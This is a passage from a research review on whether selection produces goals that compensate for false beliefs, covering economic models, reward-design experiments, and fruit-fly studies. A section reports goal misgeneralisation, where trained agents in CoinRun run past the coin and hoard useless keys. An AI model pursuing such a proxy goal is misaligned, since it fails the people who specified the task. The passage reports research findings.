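Suppose every animal has the exaggerated belief and the weak dislike, and a mutant appears with neither error. If animals reproduced by copying themselves, the mutant would leave about 2% more offspring than the others, and its descendants would eventually replace theirs.

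When reproduction takes two parents, the mutant has to mate with an ordinary animal. If each offspring is equally likely to get each trait from either parent, a quarter of them inherit both of the mutant's traits, a quarter inherit neither, and half inherit just one. A couple in a stable population leaves about two offspring, so on average the mutant leaves only about half an offspring with both traits. Offspring with just one new trait have a fitness of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for most animals, so they become rarer in each generation. The better pair of traits dies out because inheritance keeps separating the two traits.

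This result holds only if the available traits are far apart. If a mutation could reduce the exaggeration slightly, the animal might lose almost nothing from the mismatch and gain something elsewhere. The population could then move towards accuracy in small steps.

### Two errors in trade

*The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper, 2017) gives the most detailed model of two errors that evolve together. The first is an error of belief called cursedness, a failure to consider what another person's willingness to trade reveals. People usually keep their best goods and offer the others, so a good that someone offers is probably worse than average, and cursedness leads to too much trade. The second is an error of valuation called the endowment effect, which makes people value a good more once they own it and so leads to too little trade.

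Frenkel and colleagues consider barter, in which two people swap goods if both agree. Each person knows the quality of their own good but not the other's. Suppose goods are worth between 1 and 3 to their owners, with all values equally likely, and any good is worth 1.2 times as much to the other person. If everyone judges value accurately, people offer only goods worth up to 1.5. Those goods are worth 1.25 on average to their owners and 1.5 to whoever receives them, so the owner of a good worth 1.5 is indifferent between trading and keeping it.

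A fully cursed trader thinks the partner's good has the average value of all goods, which is 2, so this trader expects to receive 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. To behave correctly, the trader would have to value a good worth 1.5 as if it were worth 2.4. The next table shows how four kinds of trader would do among people who trade correctly.

| Trader | Expects to receive | Offers goods worth up to | Average gain per meeting |
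|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.016 |
| Cursed only | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.035 |
| Overvalues own goods only | 1.5 | Never trades | 0 |
| Both errors | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.016 |

For the errors to cancel at every level of gains from trade, the trader must overvalue low-value goods more than high-value ones: by 60% for a good worth 1.5, 20% for one worth 2.33, and zero for one worth 3. A trader who is half as cursed needs half as much overvaluation. The pairs of cursedness and overvaluation that cancel therefore form a curve, which runs from no errors to full cursedness with strong overvaluation. Frenkel and colleagues prove that a population is in equilibrium exactly when all its members are on this curve. Everyone on it trades the same way, so selection on barter alone can't favour the accurate traders.

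Both errors are probably harmful in most activities other than trade. If offspring were copies of a single parent, accurate traders would therefore take over as soon as any appeared. With two parents, many of the accurate traders' children inherit only one of the two errors. As the table shows, a child who is only cursed trades away goods for less than they are worth, and one who only overvalues its goods misses every profitable trade. Frenkel and colleagues point out that social learning could have the same effect if people sometimes copy one habit from one mentor and a second from another.

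Even so, the population slowly becomes more accurate. Suppose both errors have size 1, a mismatch between them lowers fitness by the square of the difference, and each error also lowers fitness in other activities by 0.01 times its size. Reducing one error to 0.9 lowers fitness by 0.01 through the mismatch and raises it by only 0.001 in other activities, so the change won't spread. Reducing it to 0.995 lowers fitness by 0.000025 and raises it by 0.00005, so that change will spread. The other error can then shrink by the same amount, and the process repeats. If the errors could change only in steps of 0.1, the population would stay where it was, as in Waldman's theory.

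Frenkel and colleagues show that a population approaches the curve in relatively few steps, then takes a very long time to move along it to the accurate end. The number of steps in this second stage is inversely proportional to the importance of the other activities. Compensation is therefore a long but temporary phase in their model. Human history may have been too short for this phase to end, but only if barter mattered much more to fitness than everything else the two errors affected.

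The model also predicts that cursedness and overvaluation will be uncorrelated among members of a well-mixed population, because selection removes inherited differences and leaves only random ones. Among populations that have long been separate, those with higher average cursedness should also have higher average overvaluation. Experiments on biased beliefs in people could in principle test both predictions.

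### Beliefs that correct a distorted goal

Beliefs can also compensate for distorted values. In *Probability Weighting as Evolutionary Second-best*, Herold and Netzer (2011) ask which beliefs about probability would best serve an agent whose values are distorted. They build on prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk. People respond strongly to small gains and losses but less than proportionately to large ones, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Earlier work had suggested that the distorted values are themselves an adaptation, because an agent that perceives values imprecisely can distinguish similar outcomes better if it is most sensitive where its decisions matter most.

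Suppose an agent values a gain or loss at the square root of its size. A hunt gains it 10 units of fitness with probability 0.1 and loses it 1 unit with probability 0.9, so the average change in fitness is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 and the agent should go. But the agent values the gain at only 3.16. With accurate probabilities, it calculates 0.316 − 0.9 = −0.58 and stays at home. If it treats the probability of success as 0.25, it calculates 0.79 − 0.75 = +0.04 and goes.

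The same correction works for every gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The agent has to replace the odds of winning with their square root, so odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 0.1) become 1 to 3 (a probability of 0.25), and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. This resembles the pattern that prospect theory describes, although people in experiments stop overweighting at a probability of about one third rather than one half.

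Herold and Netzer prove that a correction based on probability alone can be perfect only if the agent values outcomes by a power of their size, such as the square root. With three or more possible outcomes, it can never be perfect, but it can come very close. When they computed the best weighting for gambles with two gains and two losses, an agent with square-root values achieved an average fitness of 0.2707, compared with 0.2714 for a perfect decision-maker. They also find that an agent that minds losses more than equal gains should overweight its chances of winning, which would offset its excessive dislike of losses.

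The model is weaker as evidence that mistaken beliefs evolved this way. Someone may know that a probability is 0.1 and still give it more weight when choosing, so the correction need not be a belief. Overweighting may also have a simpler explanation. Herold and Netzer cite a 1998 argument by Friedman and Massaro that an agent with a noisy sense of probability should adjust its estimates towards one half. This adjustment would produce a similar pattern even if the agent's values were accurate.

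Herold and Netzer offer two possible reasons why selection wouldn't remove the distortion in values instead: greater precision may require too much energy, or sexual inheritance may hold the population at a second-best adaptation. They also cite the economist Jeff Ely, who showed in 2011 that a complex organism can accumulate small patches indefinitely without reaching a better design, because a patch requires only a few changes while a new design requires many at once.

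### Mistakes that change how others behave

A false belief can survive without a goal that corrects for it if the belief affects how others respond. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), people learn from experience, but each person's model allows only certain beliefs. If a model excludes the truth, it is misspecified, and its users settle on the allowed belief that best fits what they see. Selection favours the models whose users earn the highest real payoffs.

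In a simple example, two firms choose how much to produce. Production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms understand this, each makes 4 units and earns 16. But one firm may mistakenly think the price depends only on its own output and falls by half a unit for each unit it makes. It learns the constant in that formula from the prices it sees, and ends up making 6 units. A rival that understands the market and recognises the mistaken firm will make only 3, because making more would lower the price too much. The price is then 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18. It also sees exactly the price it expected, so it has no reason to doubt its model.

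This mistake resembles one that He and Libgober call an illusion of control. It works as a commitment, since the rival produces less when it faces a firm that will produce a lot regardless. Learning makes the commitment more useful. In a larger market, where the price is 36 minus total output, the mistaken firm learns to make 18 units and earns 162, compared with 144 for an accurate firm. If it had kept the exact belief it formed in the small market, it would still make 6 units and earn only 90. He and Libgober prove that, in some environments, mistaken models can invade an accurate population only if they leave room for learning.

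The advantage depends on rivals recognising which firm holds the mistaken model. If the rival took the mistaken firm for an ordinary one and made 4 units, the mistaken firm would earn about 14.2, less than the usual 16. The advantage also disappears as the mistake becomes common. Two mistaken firms earn about 11.5 each, while an accurate firm facing a mistaken one earns about 13, so neither model would drive out the other in this market.

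An animal that forages alone has no rival to influence. He and Libgober (2020) point out in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of their paper, that an agent facing a problem alone does at least as well in the long run with a correct model as with a mistaken one, unless the available data can't identify the truth. But they assume that agents already want what selection rewards, so the result does not cover an animal with a distorted goal.

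### What the fixed rule and the stable environment contribute

Samuelson and Swinkels's result depends on beliefs being harder to change than tastes. Suppose that the agent with the best taste, y = 1/3, learns that q is 1/3. It now accepts every time, because p + 1/3 is always greater than 1/3. Its probability of success falls from 0.525 to 0.500, although its beliefs are now accurate. Over many generations, selection would remove the taste, and the probability of success would rise to 0.556.

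The taste also stops helping if q rises above about 0.42. At q = 2/3, an agent with the taste would succeed with probability 0.599, and one without it would succeed with probability 0.667. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that some features of the environment, such as the value of food, change more slowly than tastes evolve, while others, such as the best way to hunt, change too quickly for tastes to follow. A taste can correct errors about the slow-changing features, but the agent needs beliefs that respond to evidence for the fast-changing ones.

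These conditions differ between selection processes. Waldman's mechanism requires offspring that combine the traits of two parents, so it has no counterpart in the training of a single policy. A taste that offsets a faulty rule requires only that selection can change what an agent wants more easily than how it forms beliefs. Computer experiments that evolve rewards for agents with limited ability to learn come close to this case.

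Within a human lifetime, beliefs usually change faster than tastes. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, putting on 20 pounds of fat before winter may once have protected people against famine. People today can learn in minutes that they are unlikely to starve, but learning this doesn't remove the appetite.

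## Computer experiments with evolved and trained agents

Computer experiments can test whether tastes also compensate for faulty beliefs in agents that learn and plan. A researcher can hold one part of an agent fixed, let a search or simulated evolution change the rest, and measure the results.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

Researchers usually train an agent on the same reward they use to judge it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole life, while a reward function r supplies the signals the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function whose agent ends up with the highest average fitness:

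r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the history of everything the agent observes and does while learning from r, and the average covers a range of environments. The search for r* stands in for evolution, and the agent's learning stands in for an animal's lifetime.

The best reward can never do worse than one given whenever fitness rises, because that reward is among the candidates. Whether it does better depends on the agent. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) explains that an agent with no limits in its environment gains nothing from any other reward, while a limited agent may gain a lot. The paper describes the designer as in effect misleading the limited agent about the true objective for its own good. This is the computational version of Samuelson and Swinkels's argument about tastes.

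### An agent that cannot model one room

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives the clearest case of a goal making up for a wrong world model. A simulated bird moves around a small grid looking for worms. Each worm appears in one of the two right-hand corners, and when the bird eats it, the next one appears in the other. The short route between the corners passes through a dark room of two squares. The bird always has the worm's location, but the sensor for its own location gives the same reading in both dark squares. One move in ten fails and sends the bird in a random direction.

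The bird builds its world model by counting how often each action has led from one reading to another, and plans as far ahead as it needs to. In this model, the next location depends only on the current reading and the action. This is true everywhere except in the dark room, where the next location also depends on which of the two squares the bird is in. More experience cannot correct the error, because the model cannot represent the two squares separately.

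A bird rewarded only for eating keeps entering the room and leaving on the side it came from, expecting to come out sometimes on the other side. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can persist. Suppose an attempt to cross takes two steps and the walk around takes six. The bird has recorded ten exits on each side, so it expects half its attempts to succeed and crossing to take 2/0.5 = 4 steps on average. If every further attempt fails, it needs more than ten failures before the walk around looks better. With a thousand recorded exits on each side, it would need more than a thousand.

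Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward among combinations of three parts:

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + β₂ × (recent error of its model) + β₃ × (novelty of the action).

The error measure averages the bird's recent errors, so random ones tend to cancel out and mainly systematic ones count. The novelty term shrinks as the bird repeats an action. Without this term, a bird that disliked error would avoid everything at the start of its life, when its model is bad everywhere. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty.

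They also tested the bird in a second world, where a fan blows it away from the worm. Its model is wrong there too, because in the model, the bird's movements do not depend on where the worm is. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (moves at random) | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best found for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
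| Best found for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best agent that avoids the problem area | 90.3 | 82.6 |

The new reward makes the bird avoid the dark room, and the bird then eats almost as many worms as any agent could without entering the room. Its belief about the room is as false as before. In the hawk example, a wrong risk estimate and a wrong dislike cancelled out within a single decision, whereas here the goal keeps the bird away from decisions in which its false belief would matter. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) compares this kind of motivation to anxiety.

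The transfer between the two worlds is the more surprising result. A preference that corrects one error usually fails when the error changes, but a dislike of whatever the agent predicts badly can correct several kinds. However, both worlds have a detour, and the same dislike could leave the bird hungry if the only way to the worm led through the dark room.

### How the best reward depends on the limit

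In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird can see the worm at the end of one of three corridors and can learn an accurate model, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm is further away than that, a reward for eating gives it no guidance, so it moves at random. An added reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically.

The bird never needs to look more than eight steps ahead. When it plans that far, rewarding it only for eating works as well as any other reward could. When it doesn't plan at all, it acts at random whatever its reward. The added reward helps only between these extremes, where it sometimes helps as much as two extra steps of planning. So an agent's best goal may differ most from fitness when the agent is moderately capable.

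A second version of the task lets the bird plan without limit but hides the worm until the bird is on the same square. After each meal, the next worm appears in one of the other two corridors. The bird's model keeps no record of where it has already looked. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (moves at random) | 60.5 |
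| Best found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for eating does far worse than one that wanders at random. According to the paper, it gets stuck because its model wrongly predicts food where it found food before. No worm can appear there until the bird has eaten the one elsewhere. The best reward weights eating at 0.147 and actions the bird has not taken recently at 0.989. An observer would still say that the bird's purpose is to eat worms, but most of its internal reward comes from varying its actions.

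Better beliefs would help the bird more than a better reward would. In longer runs, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, while the bird with the best reward ate about 75.

Goals can also influence what an agent learns. Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with boxes in two corners, which varied from one lifetime to the next. The boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried penalized hunger less while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and when food appeared it already knew how to reach and open them. The need to open boxes, which was the same in every lifetime, ended up in the reward, but the agent had to learn where the boxes were because their positions varied.

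The design of all these experiments favours compensation. The researchers built a limit into the learner, chose which features a reward could use, and then searched only over rewards, so the search could not repair the agent's beliefs. Sorg and colleagues define an agent whose reward and learning method are chosen together, but consider finding it intractable.

Some evidence suggests that rewards are easier to improve. On a standard task in which a program must swing up a two-jointed arm, Sorg and colleagues found that rewarding the program for the height of the arm's tip often helped more than giving it a finer representation of the arm's position. Searching for a reward also takes computation, which the early experiments did not count. Bratman and colleagues gave agents a fixed amount of computation and found that, in several tasks, agents did better when they used part of it to learn a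 better reward than when they used all of it to plan.

### Evolving the goal and the world model together

In an older line of work, the reward evolved as part of the agent. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of organisms in an artificial world, each with one neural network that chose actions and another that evaluated situations. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), evolution set the starting weights of both networks, but learning changed only the action network, guided by the evaluations. An organism was born with fixed standards of good and bad and learned how to meet them. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing surviving populations.

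The evaluation network's task was easy because its inputs included the organism's own health and energy. Batali and Grundy (1996) set a harder task in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. Their worlds have 16 situations, each of which adds +1, 0 or −1 to an agent's fitness. The agent moves between situations by taking one of four actions. It sees only the number of its current situation, never its fitness.

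One type of agent has an explicit world model. A model network predicts which situation each action will lead to, and an evaluation network rates each predicted situation. The agent usually takes the highest-rated action. It trains the model network on what actually happens, while the evaluation network stays fixed for life. Evolution sets the starting weights of both networks in populations of 60 agents.

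In the one world where learning helped these agents, their average fitness rose from 0.35 in generation 50 to 0.55 in generation 200. But in every run their world models became slightly less accurate over the generations, even though training pushed towards accuracy. Batali and Grundy's explanation is that the first evaluation networks were nearly random, so an accurate model was no advantage, and selection favoured models whose errors happened to work with those evaluations. Later evaluation networks then evolved to suit the distorted models.

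The outputs of one evolved agent show how this works. In situation 1, it rates its four actions as follows:

| Action | Actual result | Fitness of actual result | Predicted result | Rating of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Situation 3 | 0 | Situation 10 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | Situation 4 | +1 | Situation 8 | 0.2147 |
| 2 | Situation 2 | 0 | Situation 10 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | Situation 3 | 0 | Situation 9 | 0.0001 |

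The agent chooses the best action even though every prediction its model makes is wrong. The model has an inborn tendency to predict situations numbered 8 or higher. This merges the 16 situations into eight pairs, and both situations in each pair happen to have the same fitness.

Batali and Grundy conclude that such distortions are often beneficial. Their published outputs for this agent allow a rough check. If the agent kept its evaluations but had a perfect model, its average fitness would be about 0.6. With the distorted model it is about 0.46, assuming the agent is equally likely to take any of the actions it rates about the same. The best possible average is 0.75. The perfect model would lead to worse choices in two or three situations and better choices in five. So although this agent's goals and beliefs evolved together, correcting its beliefs would probably have helped it. The distortion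 may have lasted only because 200 generations were too few to remove it.

A better example of a useful distortion comes from agents without a world model, which learned actions directly from their evaluations. The learning rule counted any rating above 0.5 as a success and anything lower as a failure. One agent gave high ratings to three situations whose fitness was 0. From situation 12, two actions led to harm and the other two to neutral situations. The agent overrated one of the neutral situations, so it learned to go there. This mistake helped because the learning rule did not distinguish between neutral and harmful situations when both were rated below 0.5. If the agent had rated only the good situations above 0.5, all four actions would have counted as failures, and it would have had no reason to prefer the harmless ones.

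Batali and Grundy regard any generalisation from three such simple worlds as provisional. Their experiment still comes closest to joint selection as the theory describes it, because selection acted on goals and beliefs at the same time and neither had to be accurate.

### Perception tuned to payoffs or to the world

Beliefs depend on perception, and two groups have reached opposite conclusions about whether selection makes perception accurate. In *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) simulated competition between strategies for choosing territories. Some strategies perceived how much of a resource each territory had, while others perceived only categories that reflected the territory's value to the animal. When an intermediate amount of the resource was most valuable, or when detailed perception used too much energy, the strategies that perceived value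 often drove the accurate ones to extinction.

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reply that the earlier models gave each animal a single measure of value, while real animals use the same perception for many goals. A person may see a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

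An example with invented numbers shows how both results can be right. Pools contain between 1 and 9 units of water, all equally likely, and an animal chooses between two of them. For drinking, a pool is worth 5 if it contains 5 units, and 1 less for each unit above or below that. For bathing, a pool is worth 1 for each unit it contains.

| What the animal can distinguish | Average value when drinking | Average value when bathing |
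|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| Middling pools (4–6) from all others | 3.30 | 5.00 |
| Small, middling and large pools | 3.30 | 6.33 |
| Exact amounts | 3.52 | 6.48 |

If the animal only drinks, seeing whether a pool is middling is nearly as good as seeing the exact amount of water. Exact perception does worse if it carries an extra penalty of more than 0.22. But seeing only whether a pool is middling is worthless for bathing, because it does not separate nearly empty pools from very full ones. An animal that both drinks and bathes does much better if it also tells small pools from large ones, and its categories then follow the real order of the amounts.

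The two groups therefore disagree because Hoffman's assumes one fixed goal, while Berke's assumes many goals and perception that cannot change to suit each one. If an animal's perception could switch categories whenever its goal changed, each set of categories could stay tuned to one payoff. The assumption of many goals seems more realistic for most animals.

Accuracy in these simulations also doesn't require detail, so selection may leave perception coarse without making it false. An animal that sees pools only as small, medium or large misses detail, but it still sees them correctly.

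### World models and plans learned from reward

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided in advance that an agent would have a world model, a reward or a fixed set of categories. Other researchers train an agent on reward alone and then examine what has developed inside it.

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) studied agents that could not see the world at many time steps and received the output of an internal network instead. They optimized only the agent's total reward and never trained the network to predict. The network still came to fill the gaps with something like a prediction, because an agent that received nonsense would act badly. The resulting models were imperfect, which fits the value equivalence principle.

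*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no world model or planning procedure. Using simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity, the researchers could predict the directions in which it would later move across a square or push a box. When they altered this activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow it. This is evidence that the agent uses its plan, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues cannot show from behaviour.

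Representations of goals can develop in a similar way, but less reliably. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) describes networks that evolved to find rewards without receiving a reward signal. The agents could see a bright square, but only the fitness score recorded whether they reached it. Some networks had neurons that responded to the square, but others had no obvious reward neurons and still sought rewards. So an agent's behavior can reveal a clear goal even when researchers can't easily find one inside its network.

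### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also learn an accurate enough picture of its world but still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

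The reward was correct throughout. In training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same actions and earned the same reward, so selection could not favor one over the other. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This case differs from compensation because the agent's goal does not correct any error in its beliefs.

A false belief could also explain the behaviour, as with Paul and the tiger. An agent that wanted the coin but was sure it would be at the end of the level would run there too. This explanation is less plausible in the test levels, because the agent passes a coin in plain view.

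In another experiment, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so pursuing keys as a goal in itself worked as well as pursuing them to open chests. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

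## Evidence from animals and people

Researchers who simulate evolution decide in advance which parts of an agent can change. In experiments on living animals, researchers control the conditions of selection but not which traits respond, so preferences, learning or both may evolve. Fruit flies suit such experiments because they can produce a new generation every two weeks.

### Breeding flies that learn faster

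Adult fruit flies feed on the fruit they lay eggs on, so a female can taste that a fruit is bad and lay the rest of her eggs elsewhere. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected for this ability over 51 generations. In each generation, the flies spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made from orange juice and one from pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter.

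Quinine made the pineapple bitter in odd-numbered generations and the orange bitter in even-numbered ones. An inborn preference for orange would therefore help one generation and harm the next, while a fly that learned which fruit was bitter would do well in either. Eight populations started under this regime, and eight control populations never encountered quinine.

From about generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. Their inborn preference had not changed. In tests without quinine at generations 23 and 46, they divided their eggs between the two fruits much as the controls did. But they had become faster learners with better memories:

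| | Selected flies | Control flies |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to quinine before they clearly avoided a fruit | 45 minutes | 135 minutes (pineapple) or 225 minutes (orange) |
| Avoidance after 315 minutes of exposure | About the same as controls | About the same as selected flies |
| Time after training when avoidance was still detectable | 3 hours | 1 hour |

Long training had the same effect on both groups, so the selected flies probably did not dislike quinine more than the controls did. Selection seems to have changed how quickly they learned what to expect, not what they wanted. They also learned about apple and tomato, which were not used in their selection.

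Better learning had drawbacks in fruit flies. *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that populations with improved learning competed less well as larvae. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies from long-lived populations had almost 40% less learning ability early in life. Selection will therefore improve learning only if the better decisions are worth more than what the animal gives up.

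Selecting animals for learning does not always make them learn better. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes parasitic wasps that learned colours better after ten generations of selection, but *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports no change in flies selected for how well they learned smells in a maze.

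### How learning changes the evolution of preferences

A second experiment, in Mery (2003), *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, kept the right fruit the same in every generation, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. Half the populations in each group could learn, because the wrong fruit contained quinine for the first three hours. The rest never encountered quinine, so only an inborn preference could help them.

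The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. The table shows how much the populations' inborn preferences changed, measured without quinine.

| Right fruit | Could the flies learn from quinine? | Eggs on the right fruit at the start | Eggs on the right fruit after 23 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | No | 58% | 72% |
| Orange | Yes | 58% | More than controls, but less than 72% |
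| Pineapple | No | 42% | 47% |
| Pineapple | Yes | 42% | About 55% |

When the flies could learn, they evolved a preference for orange more slowly and a preference for pineapple faster. Learning ability also improved in both groups exposed to quinine, although the improvement appeared only at generation 46 in the group selected on orange. Learning could still improve the flies' choices because their inborn preferences never came close to 100%. Biologists had usually argued that a constant environment would instead favour a fixed response, since learning has drawbacks.

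Mery explains the opposite effects with a simple model. Learning changes a fly's behaviour most when its inborn preference is weak. A fly that strongly prefers the good fruit has little to gain, and one that strongly prefers the bad fruit rarely tries the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning reduces the share of eggs on the bad fruit as follows:

| Fly | Share on the bad fruit without learning | Share after learning |
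|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 4% |
| D | 10% | 2% |

Flies A and B differ by 10 points in their inborn preference but by 25 points in their behavior, so selection between them becomes stronger. Flies C and D also differ by 10 points at birth but by only 2 after learning, so selection between them becomes weaker.

The experiment supports this model only loosely. With 58% of eggs on one fruit and 42% on the other, neither group started near the extremes, where the model's prediction is clearest. The model also doesn't explain why flies without quinine evolved a preference for orange so much more easily than one for pineapple. Nor could Mery explain why the flies selected on pineapple responded strongly when trained to avoid pineapple but only briefly when trained to avoid orange, although avoiding orange had helped their ancestors.

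Even so, this is the most direct evidence from animals that learning and preferences influence each other's evolution. Kawecki describes it in *Evolutionary ecology of learning* as the first direct evidence that learning can accelerate genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others. The flies' learning and inborn preferences both led them towards the same fruit, and either could partly replace the other. Nothing suggests that the flies had a false belief for a preference to correct, so this is not evidence of compensation.

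### When experience is a poor guide

Learning helps only if past experience predicts what will happen next. Suppose a fly's experience identifies the better fruit 90% of the time, while orange is the better fruit in 60% of generations. Flies that follow their experience will do better than flies with a fixed preference for orange. If the percentages are swapped, the flies with the fixed preference will do better.

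In 2009 Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this reasoning on flies over 30 generations. They independently varied how reliable experience was and how predictable the best choice was. Some patterns of change selected for learning and others against it, so a changing environment does not always make learning worthwhile.

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) asked why animals learn some things more easily than others. In the classic example, Garcia and Koelling (1966) found that rats learned to avoid a sweet drink if it was followed by sickness but not by an electric shock. The usual explanation is that food often causes sickness in nature, so a taste is a better sign of coming sickness than a light or a sound.

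For 40 generations of flies, Dunlap and Stephens paired quinine with colours or smells and varied how reliable each pairing was. How well the flies learned from each cue came to depend on how reliable it had been for their ancestors. Flies whose ancestors could rely on smell but not on colour became better at learning that a smell predicted quinine and worse at learning that a colour did. They had, in effect, inherited a tendency to form some beliefs more readily than others.

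This is good evidence that selection shapes how animals learn about the world, but the experiment held the goal fixed. All the flies benefited from avoiding quinine, and the researchers varied only which clue predicted the quinine. Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved flies during the pandemic, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*, so the same populations can't be tested further.

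### Is an association a belief?

A fly that avoids pineapple after tasting quinine, like a rat that avoids a food after falling ill, may have formed a belief or acquired a dislike. The association is part of a world model only if the fly expects pineapple to be bitter.

An experimenter could test whether a trained fly has learned a belief about quinine or a distaste for the smell of pineapple. Suppose a treatment made quinine harmless and pleasant to the fly without exposing it to pineapple again. A fly that expected quinine should now approach pineapple, while one that disliked the smell should still avoid it. The selection experiments did not include such a test, so they show that learning evolved but not which of the two the flies learned.

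Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017), in *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, studied how quickly flies relearn when an experimenter reverses which cue predicts a reward. Simple models assume that learning happens at a constant rate, but many animals relearn faster with practice. Such an animal has learned something about how changeable its surroundings are, which is closer to a world model than a single association is.

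A taste or smell receptor is harder to count as part of an animal's world model, since it responds to what is present now and can't predict anything by itself. It still limits the world model, because an animal can't use a difference that none of its senses detect.

### Species whose senses and tastes changed

Comparisons between species cover far more evolutionary time than any experiment, but researchers have to work out afterwards which change came first.

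Cats are indifferent to sugar. In 2005 Xia Li and colleagues traced this to a broken gene for one half of the sweet receptor. The loss of the receptor explains the behaviour without any change in what cats want, because a cat can't seek out a taste it doesn't experience. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues found that seven other meat-eating species had lost the same gene through separate mutations, which links the loss to diet. The most likely explanation is that these animals stopped eating sweet food first, and selection then stopped maintaining the receptor. This isn't evidence that selection favoured matching changes in what the animals perceive and what they want.

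Birds in general lack the gene that is broken in cats, yet hummingbirds live largely on nectar. Maude Baldwin and colleagues reported in 2014 that hummingbirds' receptor for savoury tastes had changed to respond to sugars, and that the birds' choices between sweet substances followed the receptor's responses. If the savoury receptor already made food attractive, the birds would still have liked whatever activated it, which now included nectar. Selection on the receptor alone could then have given them a new goal.

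The fly *Drosophila sechellia* lives on noni, a fruit that is toxic to most of its relatives. In 2020 Thomas Auer and colleagues transferred versions of a smell receptor gene between species and showed that changes in the receptor contribute to the fly's attraction to noni. They also found changes in the number of sensory neurons feeding into the same part of the brain and in how later neurons connect. This is a better candidate for joint selection than cats or hummingbirds, because perception and the circuits behind the fly's responses both changed. But the receptor changes account for part of the attraction, and the order of the other changes is uncertain. The evidence shows that several traits evolved to suit one diet, but it doesn't show that each was useful only because of the others.

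In 2003, John Ratcliffe and colleagues reported that common vampire bats did not learn to avoid a new flavour after becoming ill, whereas three bat species with more varied diets did. A vampire bat eats only blood and can starve after a few nights without a meal, so it would gain little from learning to avoid its only food. Its narrow goal may have made this kind of learning useless or even harmful, as joint selection would predict. The result also agrees with the fly experiments, in which learning declined when it stopped being useful. But the comparison included only one blood-feeding species, so the link between diet and learning is a correlation, and something else about vampire bats could explain the difference.

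### Are any false beliefs adaptive?

People, unlike animals, can report what they believe. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution ever favours false beliefs for their own effects. They looked for real examples of useful false beliefs, whereas Plantinga had needed only imagined ones.

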